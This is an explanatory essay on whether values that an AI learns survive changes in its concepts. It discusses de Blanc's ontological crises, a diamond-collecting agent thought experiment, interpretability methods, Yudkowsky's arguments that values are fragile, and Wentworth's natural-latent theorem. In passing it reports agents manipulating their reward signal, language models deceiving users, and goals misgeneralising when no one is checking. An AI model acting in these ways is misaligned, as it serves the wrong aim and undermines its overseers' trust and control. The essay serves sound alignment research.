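# Do Learned Values Survive a Change of Ontology? Rival Predictions and the Experiments That Separate Them

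## What an ontology shift is and how a learned value could fail under one

In artificial intelligence, an ontology is the set of concepts and variables a system uses to represent the world. A chess program's ontology contains pieces, squares and legal moves. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has a far bigger ontology that nobody wrote down, because it formed while the model learned to predict text. People's ontologies change too. Chemists once explained burning and rusting as the release of a supposed substance called phlogiston, and now explain both as the uptake of oxygen. An *ontology shift* is a change like this in the concepts themselves or in how they divide the world, rather than the addition of a fact that the old concepts can express.

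Such shifts matter for AI safety because a system's values depend on its concepts. Saying that a system values something means only that some process inside it favours that thing and so steers its choices towards it across many situations. If training has produced a preference for honest answers, that preference has to attach to whatever represents honesty inside the system. If a shift replaces that concept, the preference may have nothing left to attach to. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

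Researchers disagree about what happens to learned values when the ontology changes. On the *fragile-values view*, the values no longer refer to anything or come to refer to something different. On the *robust-values view*, they mostly carry over. This may be because any good model of the world needs the valued concepts (the *natural-abstraction view*) or because the values continue to train together with the changing world model (the *co-adaptation view*). A *mechanism-based view* makes no general prediction, because on this view the outcome depends on which internal computation carries the value and what inputs that computation uses.

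### Four kinds of change

Most of what a system learns doesn't change its ontology. Suppose a system that tracks the gem trade learns that a mine in Botswana has closed. It already had the concepts of mine, country and closure, so only its beliefs change. Even if the closure is very surprising, the system can represent it with the concepts it already has.

The nearest term in machine learning is distribution shift, where the inputs a system meets after training differ statistically from those it trained on. *The Specification Trap* (2025) separates this from a change in what the categories of value mean. Developers can in principle detect a distribution shift and correct it with new data. But once millions of people write with the help of language models, whether a person or a machine wrote a text becomes an ethical question that affects what "honesty" requires, and that question did not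 exist when the developers encoded honesty. The distinction is less sharp than the paper makes it, because retraining on new data can also change a model's categories. Still, seeing more examples of a category differs from discovering that it covers two different things.

That second discovery is a split, and the history of science has many others. Longy recounts in *Do we need two notions of natural kind* that "jade" behaved in every respect like the name of a single natural kind until the 1860s. It now covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Concepts can also merge, and sometimes one finding can support either change. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances, which chemists could not separate by their reactions but could tell apart by weight. One of them was Radium G, a decay product of radium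 with a calculated weight of 206.0, compared with 207.1 for ordinary lead. According to Schloeder's *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, Soddy was ready to call it lead, while his colleague Alexander Russell considered it a separate element. Radium G merges with lead if elements are classified by their chemistry, but if they are classified by weight, what looked like one element splits into several.

A third kind of change redescribes the same things in lower-level terms without changing any predictions. The standard example is heat. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Ice still melts as it did and summers are just as warm, but someone who pictures moving particles may feel none of what they used to feel about warmth.

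Redescriptions are seldom this clean. Once physicists describe carbon by its protons and neutrons, they notice carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Anyone who values carbon then has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. *Ontology identification*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses this case to show that translating a value into a finer description can settle a question of value that nobody had considered. It also argues that an AI system would probably face this problem well before discovering new physics, because a more efficient way of representing diamonds is enough to cause it.

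The last kind is a change in the system's model of itself. Some people are distressed by the thought that persons are "mere atoms". *Ontology identification* interprets this as an ontology shift in which their feelings attach to the brain's built-in representation of people, and they cannot find people in a picture that contains only atoms. An AI system might go from representing itself as one assistant in one conversation to representing itself as thousands of copies running at once. Any value that refers to the system itself, such as "keep my promises" or "do not let me gain too much influence", would then need to be reinterpreted. Developers cannot rely on having the system ask its programmers when in doubt, because it may also fail to find "programmers" in the new representation.

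### The diamond collector

We can compare the views using one invented case. Trainers reward an agent each time it brings back a diamond. The agent learns to recognise diamonds by their sparkle and hardness, which works because every very hard, sparkling stone on the training ground is a diamond. Later it learns that there are two kinds of very hard, sparkling stone, one made of carbon and the other of silicon carbide.

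Moissanite, the gem form of silicon carbide, really has been mistaken for diamond. It is named after Henri Moissan, who in 1893 took his first natural crystals of it for diamonds and corrected himself only in 1904. In *Synthetic Moissanite*, Nassau, McClure and colleagues (1997) measured its hardness at 9¼ on the Mohs scale, compared with 10 for diamond, and found that the thermal probes then on the market reacted to it as if it were diamond. *Ontology identification* discusses an older, related case in which programmers hand-code an agent's goal of making diamonds, choosing diamond because it has a crisp definition (carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms). The collector instead learned its goal, from rewards in situations where the difference between the two stones never mattered.

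The agent might now collect only diamonds and leave the silicon carbide. That would require something in the agent that ties the value to the carbon stones, such as a concept of diamond that always included more than the two marks. Or it might collect both kinds, because the value followed the marks. In that case its behaviour in the old environment would not change at all, and a researcher who only counted sparkling stones would report perfect stability.

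The agent might stop caring about diamonds because the concept "sparkling hard stone" drops out of its working model and no other concept replaces it. It would then do something else, or not much at all. Or it might acquire a coherent but different goal. If the value attaches to sparkle alone, the agent should prefer silicon carbide to diamond. Nassau and colleagues put silicon carbide's dispersion (the spreading of white light into colours that gives a stone its fire) at 0.104, more than twice diamond's 0.044. If the value attaches to carbon, the agent may fill its store with graphite.

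Arbital gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently rational agent would end up with the right one of these. An agent that has stopped valuing warmth is consistent with itself, and so is an agent that now values disordered kinetic energy the way it once valued warmth, so a desire for coherence alone gives an agent no reason to prefer either. The entry recommends carrying the value over, but as a norm rather than a forecast of what trained systems will do, so neither camp can count it as a prediction.

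Telling the responses apart takes more than one kind of choice. The table shows how each version of the agent would choose between two objects of equal weight, assuming it can tell the objects apart.

| What the agent does after the shift | Diamond or silicon carbide | Silicon carbide or pebble | Diamond or graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to diamonds | Diamond | No preference | Diamond |
| Collects both kinds | No preference | Silicon carbide | Diamond |
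| Stops caring | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Different goal: sparkle | Silicon carbide | Silicon carbide | Diamond |
| Different goal: carbon | Diamond | No preference | No preference |

*Referent tracking* is the share of test cases after a shift in which behaviour still serves the thing the value was supposed to be about. Over a hundred choices between a diamond and a silicon carbide stone, the agent that keeps to diamonds scores close to 100%. So does the agent that now wants carbon, and only a test with graphite would reveal the difference. The agent that collects both stones and the agent that has stopped caring each score about 50% by chance, and only choices that include a pebble or graphite can distinguish them. A score from one kind of test can therefore hide the differences in dispute.

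All of this assumes an *intended referent*, the thing in the world that the trainers meant the value to be about, whatever the system now calls it. Here they meant diamonds, so collecting both kinds is a failure, but it would have been a success if they had wanted pretty stones for rings.

Under the causal theory of reference, first outlined by the philosopher Saul Kripke, the training history could settle the matter without asking the trainers. The theory holds that a word for a natural kind refers to whatever shares the inner constitution of the samples that first received the name. Every training stone was carbon, so silicon carbide was never included. Schloeder argues against the theory, following Friedrich Waismann, who held that earlier usage can leave a new case with no right answer. For example, the old use of "mother" doesn't determine whether the word refers to the woman who provides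 the egg or the woman who carries the child. Schloeder's evidence comes from chemistry. For about a decade after 1913, chemists spoke both of many elements in one place in the periodic table and of one element with many isotopes, and Schloeder finds no trace of a debate over which was correct. A causal theorist can reply that the chemists had more pressing concerns, and the absence of a debate is weak evidence about meaning.

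On either theory, experimenters have to fix the intended referent before the shift and check what the training samples contained. Otherwise, they could count almost any outcome as a success. If the rewarded pile had included a few silicon carbide stones, the case would resemble jade, a name that covers two different minerals. Even Kripke allowed that when a sample turns out to be mixed, people may declare two kinds or drop the word.

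### How researchers cause a shift and look for the value

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and the training algorithm reduces its errors by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Most of its concepts form at this stage. *Finetuning* then trains the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, or on rewards for good answers, and shapes how it behaves as an assistant. A language model therefore usually has a concept of diamond before anyone rewards it for a preference about diamonds.

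A *weight edit* changes selected weights directly to alter one association and leave the rest alone. The best-known methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, rely on a search for the layers to edit, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The researcher interferes with the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), finds the layers where this disturbs the model's recall of a fact, and edits the weights in those layers. But a network can hold the same information in several places, so a part that strongly affects recall may be only a small piece of the mechanism.

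*Steering* adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. A common way to compute this direction, *v*, is to average the activations over examples that show a concept or behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. Steering then replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. One could take the direction that separates diamonds from silicon carbide in the collector, add it while the agent examines a silicon carbide stone, and see whether the agent picks the stone up. If it does, the direction influences the choice. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding much more, because a steering vector may change several features at once and may fail on other tasks.

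A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to tell from a model's activations whether a concept is present. Probes find correlations, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) stresses that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. A probe that finds the carbon distinction inside the collector therefore shows that the information is there, but not whether the agent uses it to choose. A failed probe doesn't show that the concept is gone, either. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one stage of training works less well at another because the model's internal directions drift, so an old "diamond" probe may fail on a retrained model only because the concept has moved.

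Researchers can use these tools to cause an ontology shift, called an *induced shift*, in three ways. Editing experiments alter the weights or activations of a trained model. Retraining experiments teach the model new beliefs, often by *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains it on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. For the collector, these could be invented gem handbooks. Environment experiments leave the model as it is but change what it encounters, for instance by scattering silicon carbide over the field or putting a page of gemmology in the prompt.

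An edit can damage the value directly, and further training can overwrite it as a side effect. Either would look like a value that failed because the concepts changed. In a new environment, the agent may never revise its concepts, in which case its steady behaviour is not evidence that the value survives a shift.

### When a result counts

A result separates two views only if it is more probable under one than under the other. If the collector is told that a mine has closed, it will presumably go on collecting diamonds. That is no evidence for robust values, because the fragile-values view concerns changes of concept and predicts the same thing. If the collector is taught the difference between carbon and silicon carbide and keeps to diamonds in every kind of choice in the table, that is some evidence for the robust-values view. The less probable this outcome is under the fragile-values view,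 the stronger the evidence, and a likelihood ratio makes the comparison exact. These predictions about the collector are inferred from each view's premises. The views' proponents did not state them and have seldom put numbers on what they expect.

The result is hard to interpret if the agent collects both kinds of stone after the shift. Someone who expects fragile values will say that the value no longer picks out its original object. Someone who expects robust values can answer that the agent valued sparkling stones all along and still does. The agent's behaviour after the shift refutes neither view. A *conditional baseline* helps. Before the shift, the experimenter asks the agent to suppose that such stones are of two kinds and records which it would collect. If it already chose both, the shift exposed a mismatch left by training. If it chose only the carbon stones but collected both after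 the shift, something about the value changed.

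## The case that learned values break when concepts change

The argument for fragile values began with agents much simpler than a language model. De Blanc considered an agent whose goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to every state in the agent's model of the world. Suppose a programmer wants the agent to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the motion of atoms. If the agent later replaces classical physics with a quantum model, atoms may not appear in the new model. The utility function assigns numbers only to the old states, so the agent can't rank its options until the function is translated to apply to the new ones.

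One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising the readings on a reward channel. De Blanc rejected the option because builders care about the outside world. The reward signal is only a proxy for that world, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

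### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensory reading that depends on that state. For each action, a matrix T gives the probabilities of moving between states. A matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

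The translation uses a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over the old states. The value of a new state is the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc required φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are nearly identical in structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one.

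To find such a map, de Blanc added a second one, φ⁻¹, which goes from old states to new ones and need not be a true inverse. There are then two ways to predict what an action will do. The agent can use the new model directly, or it can translate its state into the old model, predict there and translate the result back. The procedure compares the two predictions, makes the same comparison starting from the old model, checks the sensory readings too, and picks the maps that minimise the total mismatch:

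Σ [D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sum runs over the agent's actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (The two sensory terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes don't fit.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can move left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five squares. A hill-climbing program, which improves a random starting map by small changes, found several local optima, and de Blanc reported the best map from ten runs. It matches the two ends to the old ends, the second square to the old second and the fourth to the old third, and divides the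 middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, which is the intuitive answer.

The ends were easy to map because the agent's sensors identify them. Multiplying out the published matrices shows that the map is rough in the middle. Moving right from the middle square actually leads to the fourth square, but the prediction that goes through the old model gives that square a probability of only 0.36 and gives the right end 0.50.

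This can affect what the agent does. Suppose it had valued the four squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The map then gives the five squares values of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Even spacing would give 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3, which seems no less faithful to the original goal. The agent must now choose between the fourth square for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the right end and a 30% chance of the left. The gamble is worth 2.1, so the agent takes it under the map's values, where the fourth square is worth about 2, and refuses it under even spacing, where that square is worth 2.25.

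De Blanc called the method ad hoc and acknowledged that it is not computationally tractable for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. Another thought it was too early for any specific algorithm because choosing an ontology raises so many philosophical problems.

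Even a perfect map would not settle how to assign value when one old concept splits into two. The diamond collector's old model contains one kind of sparkling hard stone. If diamond and silicon carbide both behave as that stone did, φ maps both to it and both inherit its full value, whatever the trainers intended. Arbital's norm of carrying values over gives the same result by default, but allows exceptions. Someone who valued warmth might feel differently on learning that chilli peppers and fireplaces are "hot" in unrelated ways. De Blanc's argument establishes that a goal defined over states needs a translation, and the corridor example suggests that structure alone may not identify the right one. De Blanc's argument does not include an estimate of how often translation fails.

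### Agents that never change their ontology

One reply to de Blanc is that some agents can't have this crisis. Suppose an agent's prior (its initial probabilities for different possible worlds) and its utility function use the same ontology. Then learning only moves probability among worlds the prior already includes. Strange evidence may confuse the agent or lead it to build an elaborate explanation from its original concepts, but its utility function still applies.

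Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent of this sort, AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms and tries to make as much diamond as possible. When it sees evidence for quantum mechanics, the simplest explanation it can form is that an enormous computer, itself built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital adds that an agent which gives zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to everything in them. So the reply avoids the crisis, because the agent's utility function is always defined, but that function still doesn't refer to the real diamonds it was meant to.

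A trained neural network is unlike either kind of agent. It has no list of possible worlds or table of utilities. Its weights produce some output for any input, so its goal can't be undefined in de Blanc's sense. Its concepts aren't fixed in advance either, because further training changes the weights that represent them. But a similar question applies to the network's parts. Later layers might favour an action whenever earlier layers represent a diamond. If the earlier layers come to represent diamonds differently, the later layers might respond as before, stop responding, or respond to something unrelated. Neither de Blanc's argument nor the reply to it is enough to predict which of these would happen.

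Like AIXI-atomic, a network could fit new evidence to its old concepts. It could repeat the statement that there are two kinds of sparkling stone but still treat them as one kind whenever it predicts or plans. Researchers should rule this out before they draw conclusions from its choices.

### From electrons to "easy to understand"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the writer most closely associated with the idea that values are fragile. His essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that the future could lose nearly all its worth if the minds shaping it lacked a single component of human value. For example, a mind with every component except boredom might replay one highly optimised experience for ever. The essay is about how much would be lost through an error in values. It doesn't discuss changes of ontology or how often they would cause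 such an error.

In the experiments, an average referent-tracking score of 95% could hide a disaster if all the failures fell on one value. Yudkowsky expected such a loss to be permanent, because once the physical representation of a value is gone, nothing left in the system would motivate it to restore that value.

Yudkowsky makes the claim about concepts in item 33 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for pessimism. He writes that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from human concepts, and that whatever goes on inside GPT-3, an early large language model, would very likely not translate well into human thinking. He gave a more detailed version in a 2024 comment under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to match human ones noticeably where they serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct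 thoughts about electrons. He expects a worse match for concepts that concern actions and what one can do with things, and the worst match for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Ease is not a feature of the environment, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead group problems by which of its own methods solve them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction), so the concepts that matter most for safety are the ones most likely to be mismatched. A commenter pointed out that this is far from Yudkowsky's "utterly alien" of 2022, and that he did not present it as a change of mind.

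The graded claim is much easier to test. The word "alien" sets no threshold, so a believer can dismiss a successful translation as a surface resemblance and count a failure as confirmation. The graded claim predicts an order within a single model. Researchers can choose concepts of each type, use one method to measure how closely the model's representations match human judgements, and compare the three averages. A poor method would lower the scores, but there is no obvious reason it would produce this order. Three averages in random order would match the prediction one time in six, so a single result is weak evidence. Finding the predicted order in several independently trained models would be much stronger evidence.

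Sorting concepts into reflective and non-reflective ones is hard. The discussion under Wentworth's post lists "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective. One participant objected to "marriage", because after an annulment and a divorce a Catholic priest might say the couple had never been married, while other people would say they had. When people disagree this much, no model can match them all, so researchers would also need to measure human agreement on each concept.

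Language models add another difficulty because they learn by predicting what people write. Another participant expects any efficient model of human behaviour to represent human values fairly explicitly, because values help predict what people do. The gradient might then be flat for the concepts a model uses to predict people but steep for those that guide its own choices. This participant saw little reason for the two sets of concepts to coincide.

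The gradient also describes how well concepts match at one moment. It applies to ontology shifts only if the concepts that the environment constrains least are the ones that later training changes most. That is plausible, but Yudkowsky doesn't say it in the comment.

### How far the disagreement is about concepts

Wentworth's best guess at the smallest difference in belief that would explain the rest of the disagreement with Yudkowsky was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural-abstraction hypothesis and expects an AI's concepts to be alien where it matters. The natural-latent theorem gives conditions under which one model's concepts can be translated into another's. If the natural-abstraction hypothesis fails, a faithful version of a human concept would be very long when written in the AI's internal terms, and training would need great precision to instil it. Wentworth would then consider a 99%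 chance of doom reasonable, but puts perhaps 10–20% on Yudkowsky being right about the hypothesis.

To show what failure could look like, Wentworth described an AI that models the world directly as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by predicting which answers the grader will mark as correct, without using the concepts in the questions. One commenter thought such an AI could still do what people ask, because it could learn what they mean by "the company", or by "accepting" a plan for it, just by predicting what they would answer. Another replied that this works as long as there is a person whose answers it can predict. When nobody is checking, the AI's judgment of what a human would accept depends on stand-ins it learned in its own terms, and those may extend to new cases in strange ways.

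This second commenter also argued that experimenters can't reproduce a situation in which they are absent, which would mean that no experiment could test for the most serious failures. That seems too strong, because experimenters can withhold feedback on a whole class of cases during training and have people judge the model's choices afterwards. There is also a limit to how alien a capable AI could be because, as another participant argued, an AI with wholly foreign concepts couldn't learn from human science and would have to redo it through slow experiments.

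In his comment, Yudkowsky also doubts that current machine learning can reliably aim a system at a concept its builders choose, even if the AI shares human concepts. He guessed that this doubt explained more of his disagreement with Wentworth, but Wentworth answered that they probably agree here and that his hopes rest on other methods. The reasons for the doubt, given in MIRI's list, are that training acts on observable behaviour and that nobody knows a general way to make a system care about a particular thing in the world instead of some function of its inputs and rewards. Yudkowsky cites evolution as a precedent, since it selected people strictly for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception.

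Both doubts imply that an AI will serve the wrong thing, so an experiment that measures only the end result can't distinguish them. A conditional baseline can, because a badly aimed value already misses the intended referent before the shift. If a model serves the intended referent in 60% of cases at baseline and 55% after the shift, the net loss is 5 points, and the other 40 points of failure were there from the start. Even those 5 points could come from the extra training, so the experiment also needs a control model that receives the same amount of training with no change of concepts. It helps to begin with models that score well, because a badly aimed value leaves the score little room to fall.

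### Predictions for experiments

The predictions in MIRI's list mostly concern systems far more capable than today's. Applying them to current models assumes that the same processes already operate at lower capability. Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt this when he warns in the list that many problems will not appear naturally until systems are dangerous.

The predictions about editing are all derived. If researchers change how a model represents a valued concept and leave the rest of the network alone, the value should often fail to follow. The model would answer factual questions correctly in the new terms, but its choices would no longer serve the intended referent. An edit of the same size to an unrelated concept should do less harm. If the gradient extends to shifts, values that depend on reflective concepts should suffer most. The value should not return if the model is used further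 without more training.

Retraining is closer to what Yudkowsky discussed. He predicted that capabilities generalise further than alignment, because contact with the world corrects a system's false beliefs but not a goal that merely fitted the training cases. He also predicted that training away a dangerous behaviour in a toy setting would produce local patches, which would almost certainly break inside a superintelligence. These predictions suggest that a current model finetuned on documents that teach a new set of concepts should apply them well in factual tasks, while its referent tracking falls or recovers much more slowly. Equal losses in both would look more like general damage from training.

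Yudkowsky stated that even hard training on an exact objective does not make a system keep pursuing that objective when its environment changes. This claim is about whether training instills the intended aim, and it could hold for a system that never revises its concepts. The prediction about concept change is an inference, and testing it requires two equally unfamiliar environments. In the first, the old concepts still work. In the second, features that used to occur together no longer do, which alignment researchers call model splintering, and the agent has to form new concepts. Referent tracking should fall further in the second environment.

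Yudkowsky also stated that rapid gains in capability may break many of the conditions that alignment depends on at about the same time. This implies that a conceptual shift of a given size should do more harm in more capable models. If a value survived in one model, proponents could say that the model was too weak for the problem to appear. They would find it harder to explain harm that stayed flat or shrank as capability increased over a wide range.

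## The natural-abstraction case that valued concepts survive

The natural-abstraction view predicts nearly the opposite for capable systems. The better they model the world, the more their concepts should match people's, so values attached to those concepts should still apply to the same things. Wentworth's short summary of the hypothesis starts from the idea that abstraction, in practice, means summarising the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. These summaries are often small, though they need not be. To predict how a tank of gas will warm a room, an engineer needs a few numbers such as its temperature, not the paths of its molecules. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones.

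### The theorem on natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when an agent can be certain that one of its concepts also exists, in some form, in another agent's model. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them differently. Alice's explanation uses a latent variable A, and Bob's uses a latent variable B. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent infers rather than observes, such as the bias of a die.

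A latent satisfies *mediation* if the two parts of the world are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) · P(X₂ | A)

To someone who already knows A, observing X₁ gives no further information about X₂. A latent satisfies *redundancy* if either part is enough to work it out:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one chunk gives you no further information about those in a distant one.

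The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent A is a function of Bob's latent B, whichever B he uses, if and only if A is a natural latent.

The "if" half has a short proof. Given any value of Bob's latent B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, because B satisfies mediation. But A is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, and a quantity that two independent variables each determine can't vary. So for each value of B there is only one possible value of A. For the "only if" half, Bob's latent could be a complete record of X₁ or a complete record of X₂, since either trivially satisfies mediation. For A to be a function of Bob's latent in both cases, X₁ alone must determine A and so must X₂ alone, which means A satisfies redundancy.

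A variant of the diamond collector's problem gives a small numerical example. A rough stone is either a sparkling hard gem or a dull pebble, with equal probability. A jeweller saws it in two and tosses a coin for each half to decide whether to polish it round or square. X₁ is the look and shape of the first half, and X₂ is the look and shape of the second. The eight possible combinations each have probability 1/8.

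The halves are not independent. The first is a round gem with probability 1/4 and the second is a square gem with probability 1/4, but both happen with probability 1/8 rather than 1/16. Let A be the kind of stone, gem or pebble. If the stone is a gem, each event has probability 1/2 and both happen with probability 1/4, so mediation holds. Either half reveals the kind, so redundancy holds too.

Bob has learned that gems come in two equally common kinds, diamond and silicon carbide, which look the same in this setting. His latent has three values (diamond, silicon carbide and pebble) with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Bob's latent determines Alice's, as the theorem guarantees. Alice's latent leaves one bit of uncertainty about Bob's when the stone is a gem, or half a bit on average over all stones.

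So the theorem guarantees that the concept "sparkling hard stone" survives the split. But as with de Blanc's map, a collector whose value attached to that concept would keep collecting both kinds of stone, even if the trainers meant only diamonds.

Real cases satisfy the two conditions only approximately. The theorem then says that someone who knows B has an uncertainty about A, in bits, of at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The median of the first batch, which is whether heads or tails came up more often, is almost always the median of the second as well, and seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most twice that uncertainty about the median, or about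 0.12 bits.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that predictions stay the same, which limits the experiments it covers. Redescribing heat as the motion of particles leaves predictions unchanged, so the theorem applies. But training a model to believe a false fact, or moving an agent into a world with different physics, is meant to change predictions. The theorem gives no guarantee about concepts that depend on the changed predictions.

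The theorem may still cover other concepts in the same model. A reply in the discussion under *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that the agents need to agree only about the chosen parts of the world. For example, a model that comes to believe silicon carbide cures headaches still makes the same predictions as before about how the stone sparkles. Experimenters who implant a belief could therefore measure which predictions changed and apply the theorem to the rest.

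The guarantee is also limited because the function from B to A can be arbitrarily complicated. Bob's lazy latent, a full record of X₁, contains the temperature of a gas in the theorem's sense even if nothing in Bob's mind computes a temperature. A value can't guide choices using a quantity that the system never computes. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, which they don't prove, for why real systems should compute natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which should favour it in systems with limited bandwidth. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which should favour it in systems that can't rely on any single input.

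Not every part of the world has a natural latent, either. An exact one exists only if the two parts are independent given some constraint that always holds between them. This condition is easy to picture for temperature but much harder for honesty. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as a low-level tool and predicts that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will require structures built out of several of them. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to extend their result to a looser, "stochastic" type of natural latent by proving that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists too. An update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof and lists the problem as open.

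### The inputs to values and goodness itself

Wentworth claims that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, but is agnostic about whether the values themselves are. People cared about their friends and about handsome trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so human values, whatever they are, take high-level concepts as inputs. Wentworth considers it an empirical question which value-laden concepts are natural.

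The researcher davidad (David Dalrymple) makes the much bolder claim that goodness is a natural abstraction. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models went beyond mirroring human values and came to grasp what it means to be good. He thinks the most efficient route to strategic ability involves learning basically all human concepts and finding more coherent versions of them. Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in the dialogue, thinks that neither people nor models have found any such abstraction. He expects models to learn what people think is good more easily than what is good, and he reports that models' moral answers contradict one another and depend heavily on the prompt.

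The claims predict different experimental results. Suppose researchers teach several separately trained models a new ontology in which a person can exist as a thousand simultaneous copies. If only the inputs are natural, the models should still agree on what counts as a person, a promise or an injury, but they could disagree about whether a promise to one copy binds you to the others, or whether a thousand identical pains are a thousand times as bad. If goodness is natural, they should converge on those questions too. The claims also differ on whether a model could recover a missing value. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom has all the right inputs but lacks one value, and nothing in Wentworth's claim implies that it would notice. If goodness were one coherent concept, a capable model should be able to reconstruct the missing value from the others, much as a student who understands integration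 can rederive a forgotten formula. These predictions are inferred from the claims, and neither Wentworth nor davidad states them.

Davidad's evidence is hard to assess from outside. He says that question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture the abstraction at all, and that people with over a thousand hours of experience with language models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. Alfour answers that anyone who spends that long with a model has let it shape their judgement. Davidad also cites emergent misalignment as a sign that models generalise normative concepts broadly. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. He concedes that current models often deceive their users, but blames reinforcement learning on coding tasks and adversarial instructions. That explanation may be right, but it makes his claim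 difficult to refute, because he can count honest behaviour as support while blaming dishonest behaviour on the training. His forecast that the classic moral dilemmas will largely dissolve by 2032 can at least be checked then, but Alfour's complaint about prompts is easier to test now. A model with a firm grasp of goodness should give the same verdict when researchers reword a case without changing its morally relevant facts.

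### Convergence without naturalness

Separately trained models might share a concept because of the world they learn about, or because the models themselves are similar. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) develops the second explanation by analogy with evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because they all had to swim fast and efficiently. That shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without one, and they have a very different shape. Concepts might likewise converge when learners have similar data, computational limits and tasks, and the agreement could disappear if any one of these changed.

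The essay's main example is image classifiers. A classifier shown a photograph of an apple labels it "apple", as a person would. If an optimiser then adjusts the pixels very slightly to push the classifier towards "toaster", the classifier confidently labels the image a toaster, though it still looks like an apple to people. The classifier's concept of a toaster therefore matched the human one on ordinary photographs but stopped matching once an optimiser searched for differences between them.

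*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* also describes a follow-up in which Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on the same image at several resolutions at once and required the answers to be consistent. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could recognise. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the optimiser drew a dark contour and reused the white pixels as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it coloured the elephant green and added spikes. The human-like concepts were already available in the same photographs, but the classifiers learned them only under this extra constraint.

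The essay raises a parallel concern about goodness, that a model's concept might match the human one in nearly every case anybody checks but diverge under strong optimisation, such as more reinforcement learning. Finding high agreement on ordinary moral questions can't distinguish this possibility from the natural-abstraction view, because both predict that agreement.

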